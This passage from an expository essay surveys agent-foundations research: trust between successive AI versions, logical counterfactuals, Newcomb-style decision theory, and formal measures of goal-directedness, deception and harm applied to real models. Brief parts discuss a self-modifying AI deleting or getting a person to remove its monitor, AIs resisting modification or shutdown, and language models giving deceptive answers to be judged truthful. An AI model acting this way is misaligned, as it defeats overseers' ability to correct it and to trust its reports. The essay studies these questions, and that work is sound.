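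Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. In practice, test scores have replaced proof. In the recent *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code, producing a branching family of modified versions. Earlier systems favoured the versions that did best on programming tests, on the assumption that these would also produce the best descendants. Wang and colleagues found that test performance was a poor guide to a version's potential for further improvement, and proposed judging a version by its whole line of descendants instead.

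This is a statistical form of the problem of trusting a successor. A good score describes one generation, but trust depends on what later generations will be like. Wang and colleagues studied coding ability, which researchers can measure again in every generation. It is harder to test whether a safeguard will survive, because a more capable version may behave well until it meets a situation that no test covered.

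Developers could forbid a system from changing certain parts of itself, such as the code that monitors it. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the system would delete its monitor given the chance, developers must block every way of doing so, including persuading a person to do it. A tiling theorem would help by showing that the system would not choose to delete the monitor.

People are in the same position as the greenhouse program when they decide whether to rely on an AI that knows more than they do. They cannot check each of its decisions in advance, so they need some general reason for confidence. Demski and colleagues think that whether people can trust AIs is perhaps more important than whether AIs can trust their own successors. They also apply their idea of trust in reverse. An AI that trusted people in this sense would not want to interfere if somebody tried to modify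 it or shut it down.

Demski and colleagues say that tiling theorems have "a long way to go" before they offer much practical advice on any of this. MATS's *Abram Demski* describes a project that Demski supervises at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The project represents human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and the progress of AI as another, and aims to find out when the first should trust the second. A later MATS description says that, if the work goes well, it would produce advice for engineers who build language models. Demski is meanwhile trying to guess that advice so that researchers can try some of it on present systems.

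## How can an agent evaluate actions it will not take?

An agent chooses by comparing what would follow from each of its options, but it takes only one. If the agent is a program, its code and inputs determine which one. The statement "this program takes the other option" is then false in the same way that "2 + 2 = 5" is false. In logic, "if P, then Q" is true for any Q when P is false. An agent that can deduce its own choice can therefore prove both that the other option would make it rich and that it would make it poor.

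A logical counterfactual is one whose premise contradicts a mathematical fact. The easy cases matter because they show that the usual definitions of "what would happen" fail even when the agent knows everything about its world. Nobody expects that knowing their own code will make advanced machines get easy choices wrong.

### The five-and-ten problem

A program can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and all it cares about is money. Demski and Garrabrant give it roughly this code:

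1. Search for a long time for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the five, I get $x$ dollars, and if I take the ten, I get $y$ dollars", where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, take the five.
3. Otherwise, take the ten.

The program's world is just as simple, because it pays out whichever bill the program takes. No proof should ever favour the five, so we would expect the program to reach the last line and take the ten. But consider this statement, where $A$ is the program's action and $U$ is the money it gets:

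$$S:\quad (A = 5 \rightarrow U = 5) \;\text{ and }\; (A = 10 \rightarrow U = 0)$$

The second half looks wrong. But suppose a proof of $S$ exists. The search finds it and, since 5 is more than 0, the program takes the five. It gets five dollars, so the first half of $S$ is true. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half has a false premise and is also true. So if $S$ is provable, $S$ is true.

This argument uses only the code of the program and its world, so the formal system whose proofs the program searches can also prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$". By Löb's theorem, the system proves $S$. The program finds that proof and takes the five.

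The program rejects the ten because it has proved that the ten is worthless, and the proof is valid only because the program rejects the ten. More thinking makes the outcome worse, since a program that stopped searching early might never find the proof and would then take the ten by default. People can have equally absurd thoughts about a choice they won't make, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the five", but they still take the ten.

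Demski and Garrabrant argue that if a machine is uncertain what it will do because its hardware might fail, its alternatives are well defined but not necessarily sensible. Suppose a robot always takes the left path, which is worth 5, although the right path is worth 10. It would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that damage would reduce its payoff by 50. Given that it goes right, it should expect 10 − 50 = −40, so it keeps going left. The robot has confused what would *cause* it to go right with what going right would lead to.

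### Repairs that keep the proofs

The program in the five-and-ten problem treats its two options unequally because only one is the default. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a fairer rule, in which the agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. In this problem, the agent starts with ten dollars and finds the obvious proof that taking the ten yields ten.

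A spurious proof can't mislead this agent. It takes whatever action it finds a proof for, which makes the proof's premise true, so the proved outcome must follow. If it found a proof that taking the $5 yields $10, it would take the $5 and get $5, and the formal system would be inconsistent.

The rule needs unlimited computing power, which is acceptable for an ideal. More seriously, it cannot evaluate actions when their outcomes depend on chance and no proof about them exists. It also works only for an agent reasoning about itself. Suppose we use it to advise a program that can pick High, Medium or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, but whose code always returns Low. We can prove that this program never picks Medium, so we can also prove that picking Medium would earn it 3, and the rule may recommend Medium. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether such a program has options at all, any more than a rock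 with "Low" written on it does.

Being good at prediction can even hurt an agent. In a game that Vladimir Slepnev described, a person and an agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The person writes 9, trusting the agent to predict this, and the agent writes 1.

Under another repair, known as the chicken rule, an agent immediately takes any action it proves it won't take. If its logic is consistent, the agent can never prove what it will do, so it can never refute the premise "I take the ten". Many later proposals use some version of this rule.

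### Nearest worlds and short proofs

The philosopher David Lewis set out a well-known account of ordinary counterfactuals in 1973. On this account, "If I had struck the match, it would have lit" is true if the match lights in the possible worlds most like ours in which I strike it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attempts to use similarity to say which particular counterfactuals are true have met intense criticism, even for everyday cases.

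For a fixed program, there is no possible world in which it returns a different answer on the same input, so Lewis's account makes every counterfactual that supposes a different answer true by default. This is the problem the agent started with. One could add impossible worlds, but it is unclear which of them are close to ours. If 6288 + 1048 were 7337 instead of 7336, perhaps every other sum would stay the same, or perhaps the rest of arithmetic would shift to fit. Philosophers call such statements counterpossibles and are still proposing new logics for them, as in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). An agent also needs to know how good the outcome of each impossible choice would be.

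*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* shows why proof length fails as a measure of nearness, which some researchers in agent foundations had hoped it could be. Their idea was that, although a false premise implies everything, its real consequences might be the ones with short proofs, while the rest would follow only from a long proof that the premise is false. But a short proof can assume that the agent took an action, infer that the agent's search for a proof must have succeeded, and conclude that the statement it was trying to prove is true. Each step is valid, but the argument runs from an effect back to its cause. An intervention in a causal model blocks this by cutting the arrows that lead into the action, and logic has no good equivalent.

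### Newcomb's problem

Causal decision theory evaluates actions by interventions. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, evaluates them by ordinary conditional probabilities, as the walker did when she inferred dry weather from leaving her umbrella behind. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the two rules side by side:

$$\text{evidential: } \arg\max_a E(U \mid A = a) \qquad\qquad \text{causal: } \arg\max_a E(U(a))$$

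$U(a)$ is the utility after an intervention that sets the action to $a$. Sjölander also proposes a "personal" theory, in which each agent maximises its estimate of its own counterfactual utility. If we imposed a single theory on a whole population, this one would do best under certain assumptions.

All of this assumes a model in which the agent's action is one variable with its own equation. A real agent's action comes from millions of transistors, and Soares and Fallenstein point out that a model without them may miss some effects of a choice, such as the machine overheating from the computation it takes. Even a perfect model of physical causes would not resolve Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick made famous in 1969.

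In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box A holds $1,000, and an opaque box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time puts the $1,000,000 in B if she expects the agent to take only B, and otherwise leaves B empty.

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
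| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An intervention on the action does not change the past, so the chance that box B is full is some fixed $p$ either way. Taking only B is worth $1,000,000p$ dollars and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so causal decision theory recommends taking both. But the predictor can foresee this, so agents who take both average 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, while those who take only B average $990,000.

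With these payoffs, taking only B pays more on average whenever the predictor is more than 50.05 per cent accurate. An AI's programmers might easily exceed that, since they can read its code and test copies of it. This is less clear for people. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) works through the conditions a concrete situation must satisfy to count as Newcomb's problem.

Evidential decision theory takes only B, but it fails elsewhere. In one hypothetical world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An evidential agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though quitting can't remove the lesion.

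### Intervening on an algorithm

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, tried to get both cases right. They observe that two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both answer 7336 to 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other to. A good predictor is like a second calculator, because she works out the same decision function as the agent. The lesion doesn't work out anything. Functional decision theory therefore intervenes on the output of the agent's decision function, instead of on its physical action:

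$$\text{FDT}(P, G, x) = \arg\max_a \; E\big(V \mid do(\text{FDT}(P, G, x) = a)\big)$$

$P$ is the agent's beliefs, $x$ is what it has observed, and $V$ is the payoff. $G$ is a graph of what depends on what, including on the results of calculations. The FDT inside the bracket is a variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of this same calculation.

In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from this variable to both the agent's action and the prediction. Setting it to "take only B" makes box B 99 per cent likely to be full, so the expected payoff is $990,000. Setting it to "take both" makes box B 99 per cent likely to be empty, so the expected payoff is $11,000. In the smoking case, no arrow runs from the variable to the lesion, so the agent smokes.

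The difficulty now lies entirely in specifying the graph $G$. Yudkowsky and Soares first write their theory with an operator that makes a logical statement true and updates everything else to match, but they admit that it isn't clear how to define one. They instead assume that the graph is given. They call working out such graphs from observation "perhaps the largest open problem" for the theory.

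Suppose one robot cooperates if some enormous number $n$ is even, and another, written by somebody else, cooperates if $n + 1$ is odd. The two always act alike. If the first program had returned a different answer, would the second have done so too? It would if we imagine $n$ having been odd, but not if we imagine only the first program's output changing. In a prisoner's dilemma between the robots, the right choice depends on which change we imagine. Soares and Fallenstein raise similar doubts about copies written in another programming language, and about an opponent who imitates the agent 80 per cent of the time.

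One can avoid the impossible premise by imagining a different program in the agent's place. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* notes that changing a decision in Newcomb's problem then means changing the agent's past self, and with it the predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares had already considered this approach and concluded that it leaves the same problem, because one still has to say which predictions change along with the program.

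Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, which shows that useful heuristics exist. But an agent evaluating an action it will not take may know exactly what its program returns, while someone exploring a conjecture doesn't yet know the answer.

Recent proposals mostly take the missing relation as given. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines an "embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best reply to the others under an agreed measure of how the agents' policies depend on one another. Under this definition, cooperating with a copy in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is an equilibrium. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests an agent in Newcomb's problem against predictors of varying accuracy, and the agent consistently chose the best policy. It had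 full information about the rewards, and its model already allowed predictions to depend on its policy. The experiment shows that an agent can choose well once someone has described how the predictions depend on its policy.

A different approach keeps causal decision theory and changes the agent's beliefs about where it is. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent might be the simulation, and its choice would physically cause box B to be full. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) shows that this approach does not always work. If predictions can jump when the agent's policy changes slightly, there is a problem where causal decision theory cannot justify the policy that is best to choose in advance, under any theory of self-location that meets two modest conditions.

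Many philosophers reject the goal itself. In a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, an agent following functional decision theory leaves the $1,000 behind even though it can see the million in the other box. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz holds that taking both boxes is rational here because it guarantees $1,000 more, and he disputes that we should judge rationality by how well each type of agent fares. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that agents who would take both almost never see a full box. The two sides may be analysing different concepts: the best act in a given situation, and the best program to be running when a predictor examines the agent. AI designers have a clear interest in the best program, because they write or train it before anyone predicts what it does.

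### Learning by trying

An agent could avoid defining logical counterfactuals by occasionally trying each action and recording the results. If it sometimes takes the ten at random, it will learn that the ten pays ten. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about the rest.

Exploring also has to be safe. Suppose a button destroys the laboratory, and the agent has a 1 per cent chance of pressing it each day. The laboratory then has less than a 3 per cent chance of surviving a year. A more careful agent would experiment only when it expected the information to be worth the risk, but it might never correct a false belief that some harmless action is dangerous.

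Even safe experiments can mislead an agent if others predict its actions. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* notes that exploration fails when predictors can't tell when the agent is exploring. For example, in repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem, the predictor might foresee the agent's habits but not its random departures from them. An agent that usually takes both boxes finds box B empty when it experiments with taking only B, so it gets nothing instead of $1,000. An agent that usually takes only B gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 when it experiments with taking both. In both agents' records, taking both boxes earns more, but an agent that makes a habit of it earns $1,000 a round instead of $1,000,000.

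Demski and Garrabrant give a more ordinary example, in which someone applies to be a security guard. An interviewer who judges character well may not foresee a single random theft, so the applicant would gain from it. But the interviewer would foresee a policy of stealing and reject the applicant.

### Troll Bridge

A definition can handle all the earlier examples and still fail. Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, presents a test designed to show this. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses the bridge because its logic is inconsistent, a troll will blow the bridge up, for a payoff of −10. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, a rule that handles the five-and-ten problem well.

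The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to −10, and suppose I cross anyway.
2. I would cross only if I had also proved a better payoff for crossing.
3. I would then have proved two different payoffs for something I actually do, so my logic would be inconsistent.
4. The troll would therefore blow up the bridge, and crossing would lead to −10.
5. So if I can prove that crossing leads to −10, it is true that crossing leads to −10.

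By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, so it wades through the stream.

This agent acts only on proofs and can't prove that its own logic is consistent, so its refusal to cross the bridge is understandable. Its certainty that the bridge would explode if it crossed is harder to defend, especially since the same problem arises for an agent that uses probabilities and doesn't need proof to act. That agent maximises expected value and follows the chicken rule, so it crosses at once if it ever gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. A similar proof makes the agent certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, however unlikely it thinks an inconsistency is. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion reduced its score by only a millionth of a point. A learning agent based on logical induction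 can cross safely many times, then discover the proof and never cross again.

One reader thought the reasoning sane, since an agent that crosses must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski granted that it wasn't obviously wrong, but compared the agent to a chess player who rejects a move without looking at the position it leads to, because the player assumes that only a lunatic would make the move and that a lunatic would play the rest of the game badly.

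Nobody expects to meet such a troll, but the example is a counterexample to theories of counterfactuals, as Gettier's cases were to theories of knowledge. Agents that use something like the chicken rule fail at the bridge, while agents without it accept spurious proofs of the five-and-ten kind, which are a much more common problem.

### Counterfactual mugging

Agents may also have to consider *observations* they did not make. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a perfectly honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega gives you $10,000 only if it predicts that you would have paid $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega, whom you will never meet again, asks you for the $100.

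Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing was worth nothing. After the toss, paying just loses $100. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent following causal or evidential decision theory refuses, while one following updateless decision theory uses the pre-toss calculation and pays.

A common objection is that another being might reward people who would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose this being, which one commenter called No-mega, gives them $10,000. If you will meet one of the two, paying is the better policy as long as the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33 per cent. The best policy therefore depends on how likely you are to meet each being, which an updateless agent already takes into account.

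A card game from Demski and Garrabrant shows that the issue arises even without strange predictors. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability $p$ that it is high. Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. When she draws a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always does that, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents a game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every game. Hiding low cards therefore reduces her average loss, because Bob can no longer infer that a hidden card is high.

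Unlike in the five-and-ten problem, the premises in these cases are possible, since the coin could have landed heads. If Omega uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, the premises are impossible again. An updateless agent has to choose as if it didn't yet know the digit, but nobody has a good account of how much other mathematics it should pretend not to know. Updateless decision theory also assumes that the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation, which an agent smaller than its world cannot do.

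### Would a capable AI correct itself?

Soares and Fallenstein show that an ideal causal agent that kept losing money to predictors would only partly improve its own decision rule. If it is about to be copied and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy, it has good reason to rewrite itself to cooperate, because the rewrite causes the copy to cooperate too. Once the copy exists, the agent sees no reason to change, because it regards the copy's choice as independent of its own.

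This leaves a weakness that others could exploit. Suppose a blackmailer obtains the agent's original code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident of being paid. An agent that would certainly refuse is safe. But the causal agent treats the blackmailer's prediction as something it can no longer affect, so it doesn't rewrite itself to refuse, and the blackmailer can predict that too. Real AI systems don't follow causal decision theory exactly, so this example doesn't predict what they will do. But it shows that a more intelligent agent won't necessarily fix a bad definition of "what would happen if", because it uses that same definition to judge the fix.

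### Do counterfactuals have to be true?

Perhaps there are no facts about what a fixed program would have caused by returning something else. Probability theory requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other, and doesn't determine the correct chance of rain. Demski suggested in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) that counterfactuals might work the same way. An agent could hold almost any view of its alternatives, as long as its prediction for an action matches what happens when it takes that action. This lets the agent cross Troll Bridge, because its estimate for crossing can stay high even if it has proved that crossing leads to a bad outcome.

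Demski thinks this rule is too weak. An agent that believes only in physical causes could play repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem with $1 in box A, up to $10 in box B, and a perfect predictor. If it takes only box B as an experiment, it gets $10 and concludes that it would have got $11 by taking both. Since it didn't take both, nothing contradicts this conclusion, and it can go on believing it forever. Demski also argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, a bookmaker can construct a set of bets on which the agent is sure to lose.

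That argument favours evidential decision theory, which fails at Troll Bridge. Demski proposed that the agent calculate the two kinds of expectation separately. They would agree in every situation that actually arises, but could differ inside a hypothetical argument. He thought this had a good chance of basically solving the problem, but hadn't constructed such an agent.

Demski and Garrabrant had already warned that calling counterfactuals subjective doesn't remove the puzzle, because intelligent agents do something when they decide and we can't yet say what it is. Designers can avoid part of the puzzle because they stand outside the problem. They can test one program, then another, and compare the results without imagining either one acting contrary to its own code. But someone must first separate the agent from the rest of the test, and a machine facing a new situation has to do that itself.

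## Have formal definitions been used on real AI systems?

Researchers have applied formal definitions of goal-directedness, harm and counterfactuals to working AI systems. Most of these systems were small or are now out of date, and the researchers usually had to fill in by hand what the theory left unspecified. Other definitions have so far been used only in arguments about hypothetical systems. Interchange interventions, which test whether a simple account of a network is faithful to it, are still the most direct application to real models.

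### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's intentional stance as how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming it has a certain goal than by assuming it acts at random.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants cheese but sometimes slips up can give its usual move a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.5. The score is the average gain in the logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to what the mouse actually does:

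$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19$$

A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the most possible for a single choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. The general definition is:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi} \sum_{D} \left[\ln \pi'(D \mid o_D) - \ln \frac{1}{|D|}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, $D$ is a decision with $|D|$ options, and $o_D$ is what the system observes before making that decision. The prediction $\pi'$ must be the most random behaviour that achieves a given level of success at the goal $U$, so that the observer assumes nothing beyond the goal and how well the system pursues it.

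Every system, including the rolling rock, perfectly pursues the goal of behaving exactly as it does. The measure avoids this problem if the goal concerns something other than the system's own behaviour, such as who ends up with the cheese. It also gives a score of zero to any goal the system cannot affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as highly as one that always reaches it, because both are equally predictable.

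MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated world of 40 squares, where a program has to reach a goal without being blown over a cliff. The best possible program scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 18.9 when any of four squares would do. The lower score makes sense because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that a system was pursuing a goal.

The measure wasn't tested on a language model, and it would reveal little about one if the goal concerned only the text the model writes. Any model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt gets the highest score for the goal of producing that reply. Someone has to choose which effects on the world to measure, and the score can be misleadingly low if they leave out the one the model is pursuing. The measure also covers only situations in which the system is observed, whereas the causal definition in *Discovering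 Agents* covers changes to those situations, which matter more for safety.

That causal definition has had little practical use on language models. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) adapted it to grade thermostats, self-driving cars, language models and people, but they assigned the grades by judgement, without running the experiments the definition requires.

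### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A model that fails at a task may be incapable of it or may not be making full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two with a ratio:

$$GD = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

$R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the result the model would get if it used its abilities fully. A weak model can therefore get a perfect score of 1 by fully using the abilities it has.

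In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each reading is typically off by about 10 per cent. Averaging nine readings of the same block reduces the typical error to about 3 per cent. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, to find out how well it could measure. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured every block that well. If random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated ones 16.8 and the model's actual ones 16.2, the model's score is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

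Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them. Conversation length didn't explain most of the shortfall, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps in one conversation. Telling a model to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall but did not eliminate it.

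The ratio gave GPT-4o a lower score than other models with similar results, a distinction that an informal notion of effort could not make. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a tower to a given specification, but no better than the other models when it also had to plan the tower. The researchers had to divide each task into parts by hand and assume that a model tries harder at a short task than at a long one. A low score may also reflect a competing goal, such as finishing quickly, which developers often train models to do. All eight models are now well behind the leading ones, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents.

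In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, text maps of mazes and had it move to a goal one step at a time. About 97 per cent of its moves were optimal on the smallest maps and 79 per cent on the largest. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs.

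The researchers then trained a probe to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real map were optimal on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many of the model's errors came from a poor picture of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This comes close to applying Biehl and Virgo's definition of an agent, under which actions are also judged by the system's own beliefs.

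The 57.9 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems, because any inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. Over all moves, the model's choices fitted the reconstructed map slightly worse than the real one, at about 83 per cent against 87. Arghal and colleagues also found that replacing the activity in a single layer, at the positions where they had read the map, didn't change the model's moves. The probe may therefore have detected information that the model doesn't use in that form.

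### Deception

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined deception using causal models of several agents. Roughly, one agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something false that the first agent does not believe.

Each part has a behavioural test. A system believes a statement if it acts as it would after observing that the statement is true, and would act differently after observing that it is false. It intends an effect if producing that effect is part of the reason for its choice. For example, suppose a sales program tells a buyer that a car has never been in an accident. If the program would have said something else to a buyer who was already certain the car had never been in one, it made the statement partly to change the buyer's belief.

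In the language model experiments, the models' goal was to have their answers judged truthful, so they had an incentive to repeat a common misconception if the judge believed it. The definition of deception distinguishes a model that believes the misconception from one that repeats it without believing it. The two need different remedies, because more knowledge should help the first but could make the second better at deceiving. Ward and colleagues also used their theory to reduce deception in language models and reinforcement learning agents.

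Anyone applying the definition to a new system still has to decide whose beliefs to include, what the system is trying to achieve, and which of its behaviours reveal what it believes. The last decision is particularly hard for a language model because its answers can change with the wording of a question.

### Harm depends on the baseline

The European Commission's proposal for an AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 29 times, and people it consulted asked for a definition. The best-known philosophical account is that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, made this exact with a causal model and a default action $\bar{a}$ to compare against:

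$$h(a, x, y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar{a}} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\; \max\{0,\; U(\bar{a}, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\}$$

Here $a$ is the action taken, $x$ the circumstances, $y$ the outcome, and $U$ how good the result is for the person affected. $Y_{\bar{a}}$ is the outcome that the default action would have produced for the same person. The formula averages over the outcomes the default action might have produced and counts only those in which the person would have been better off.

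Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Either way, 80 per cent survive, yet doctors prefer treatment 1. The table shows the share of patients that each option harms under this definition with two different defaults, if the patients' responses to the two treatments are independent of each other and of whether they would recover untreated:

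| Option | Deaths | Harmed, if the default is no treatment | Harmed, if the default is treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 per cent | 0 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Treatment 1 | 20 per cent | 0 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Treatment 2 | 20 per cent | 10 per cent | 16 per cent |

Richens and colleagues take no treatment as the default, so treatment 2 harms only the half of the patients it kills who would have recovered without it. Their result matches the doctors' preference, but this default also means that a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. They propose maximising expected utility minus $\lambda$ times expected harm, where $\lambda$ is how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid causing harm. If treatment 2 is the only one available, using it scores $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$ and leaving patients untreated scores 0.5. A doctor with $\lambda$ above 3 would therefore withhold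 it, and 50 per cent of patients would die instead of 20 per cent.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object to this consequence in *Quantifying Harm*. They compare the outcome with every available alternative and use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. An action that leaves someone below the default level counts as harmful only if it also caused an outcome worse than an alternative would have produced. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), which introduced the approach, gives the example of a successful operation, which doesn't harm a patient who ends up less than fully healthy.

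On this account, treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients, because 80 per cent of those who die on it would have lived on treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms all of the 20 per cent it kills. This includes any who would have died anyway, because the definition's test of causation allows some actual facts to be held fixed, such as the fact that the disease didn't kill the patient.

Both accounts favour treatment 1, but they disagree about whether it harms anyone, which might matter to a regulator or court. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition sometimes counts harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute except in simple models. Beckers and colleagues agree that the computation is hard in the worst case, but expect the number of variables to be manageable in many practical cases.

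Ordinary trial results are not enough to calculate the amount of harm under either definition. A trial would show that 50 per cent of untreated patients survive and that treatment 2 kills 20 per cent. Those 20 per cent might all be people who would have died anyway, or all people who would have recovered. Under the first default in the table, the harm from treatment 2 could therefore be anything from 0 to 20 per cent. The figure of 10 per cent assumes that the treatment is equally likely to kill patients in either group. Nayebi's two lamp machines raise the same problem.

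Richens and colleagues applied their definition to a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from clinical trials. They found that, with a zero dose as the default, a dose slightly below the most effective one would reduce expected harm by 90 per cent and the benefit by only 2 per cent. Looking at average benefit alone would not have revealed this useful result. The researchers supplied the default, the weight on harm and the model of how the same patient would respond to another dose.

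They also proved that if an objective depends only on actions, circumstances and outcomes, some change in the environment will make its best policy needlessly harmful, even after retraining. A policy is needlessly harmful if another action would do at least as much good with less harm. The theorem requires only mild assumptions about what the affected person wants. It gives good reason to doubt that penalties for bad outcomes can fully replace counterfactual reasoning, but it doesn't show how likely such a change is.

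### What would the model have done?

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from a text adventure to show how an exact method can give an unhelpful answer. A language model playing the game meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide, and we want to know what it would have done if it had met a lion.

A language model gives a score to every possible next token, a word or fragment of one, and then picks partly at random. We can represent the choice as adding random noise to each score and taking the highest total:

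$$\text{token} = \arg\max_{v}\,(\lambda_v + U_v)$$

$\lambda_v$ is the model's score for token $v$ and $U_v$ is the noise. Earlier researchers followed Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals by working out which noise could have led to the observed token, then reusing it with a different prompt.

Because the model chose "2", the inferred noise favours "2". But in the lion's version of the story, option 2 is to face the lion, so the method makes the reckless choice more likely because the model was cautious before. The second scene can also have more options than the first, and the method has no inferred noise for the extra ones.

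Pona and colleagues add a variable for what the action means, such as whether it is cautious or brave. They infer the noise behind that variable, predict the variable's value in the new situation, and choose an action that fits that value. Averaging the results over all possible noise gives the model's ordinary probabilities for the new situation, as any consistent kind of counterfactual should.

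In one test, they altered the internal activity of GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, so that it would write biographies of women instead of men. They wanted to know how each of 250 biographies would have continued after the change. In another, they changed a word in the prompt and looked at the emotion in the text that followed. The table shows how often the counterfactual text had a different profession or emotion from the original:

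| Test | Token-level method | Abstract method |
|---|---|---|
| Profession, GPT-2 XL | 40 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Emotion, GPT-2 XL | 32 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Emotion, Llama 3.2 1B | 37 per cent | 5 per cent |

These results partly follow from the design, since the abstract method preserves the category that the researchers then check. Its advantage was smaller when a second language model chose the categories. For emotional text from Llama, the category changed 41 per cent of the time with the abstract method and 67 per cent with the token-level method.

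The token-level answers correctly describe what this kind of sampler would produce with the same random noise, which is a reasonable thing to ask about the software. The abstract method describes what the model would do if it kept to the same general kind of behaviour, which is usually more relevant to whether we should trust an agent. The mathematics makes this difference clear, but a person or another model still has to choose the categories, and a poor choice could hide the behaviour that matters.

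### Proofs about a model of the world

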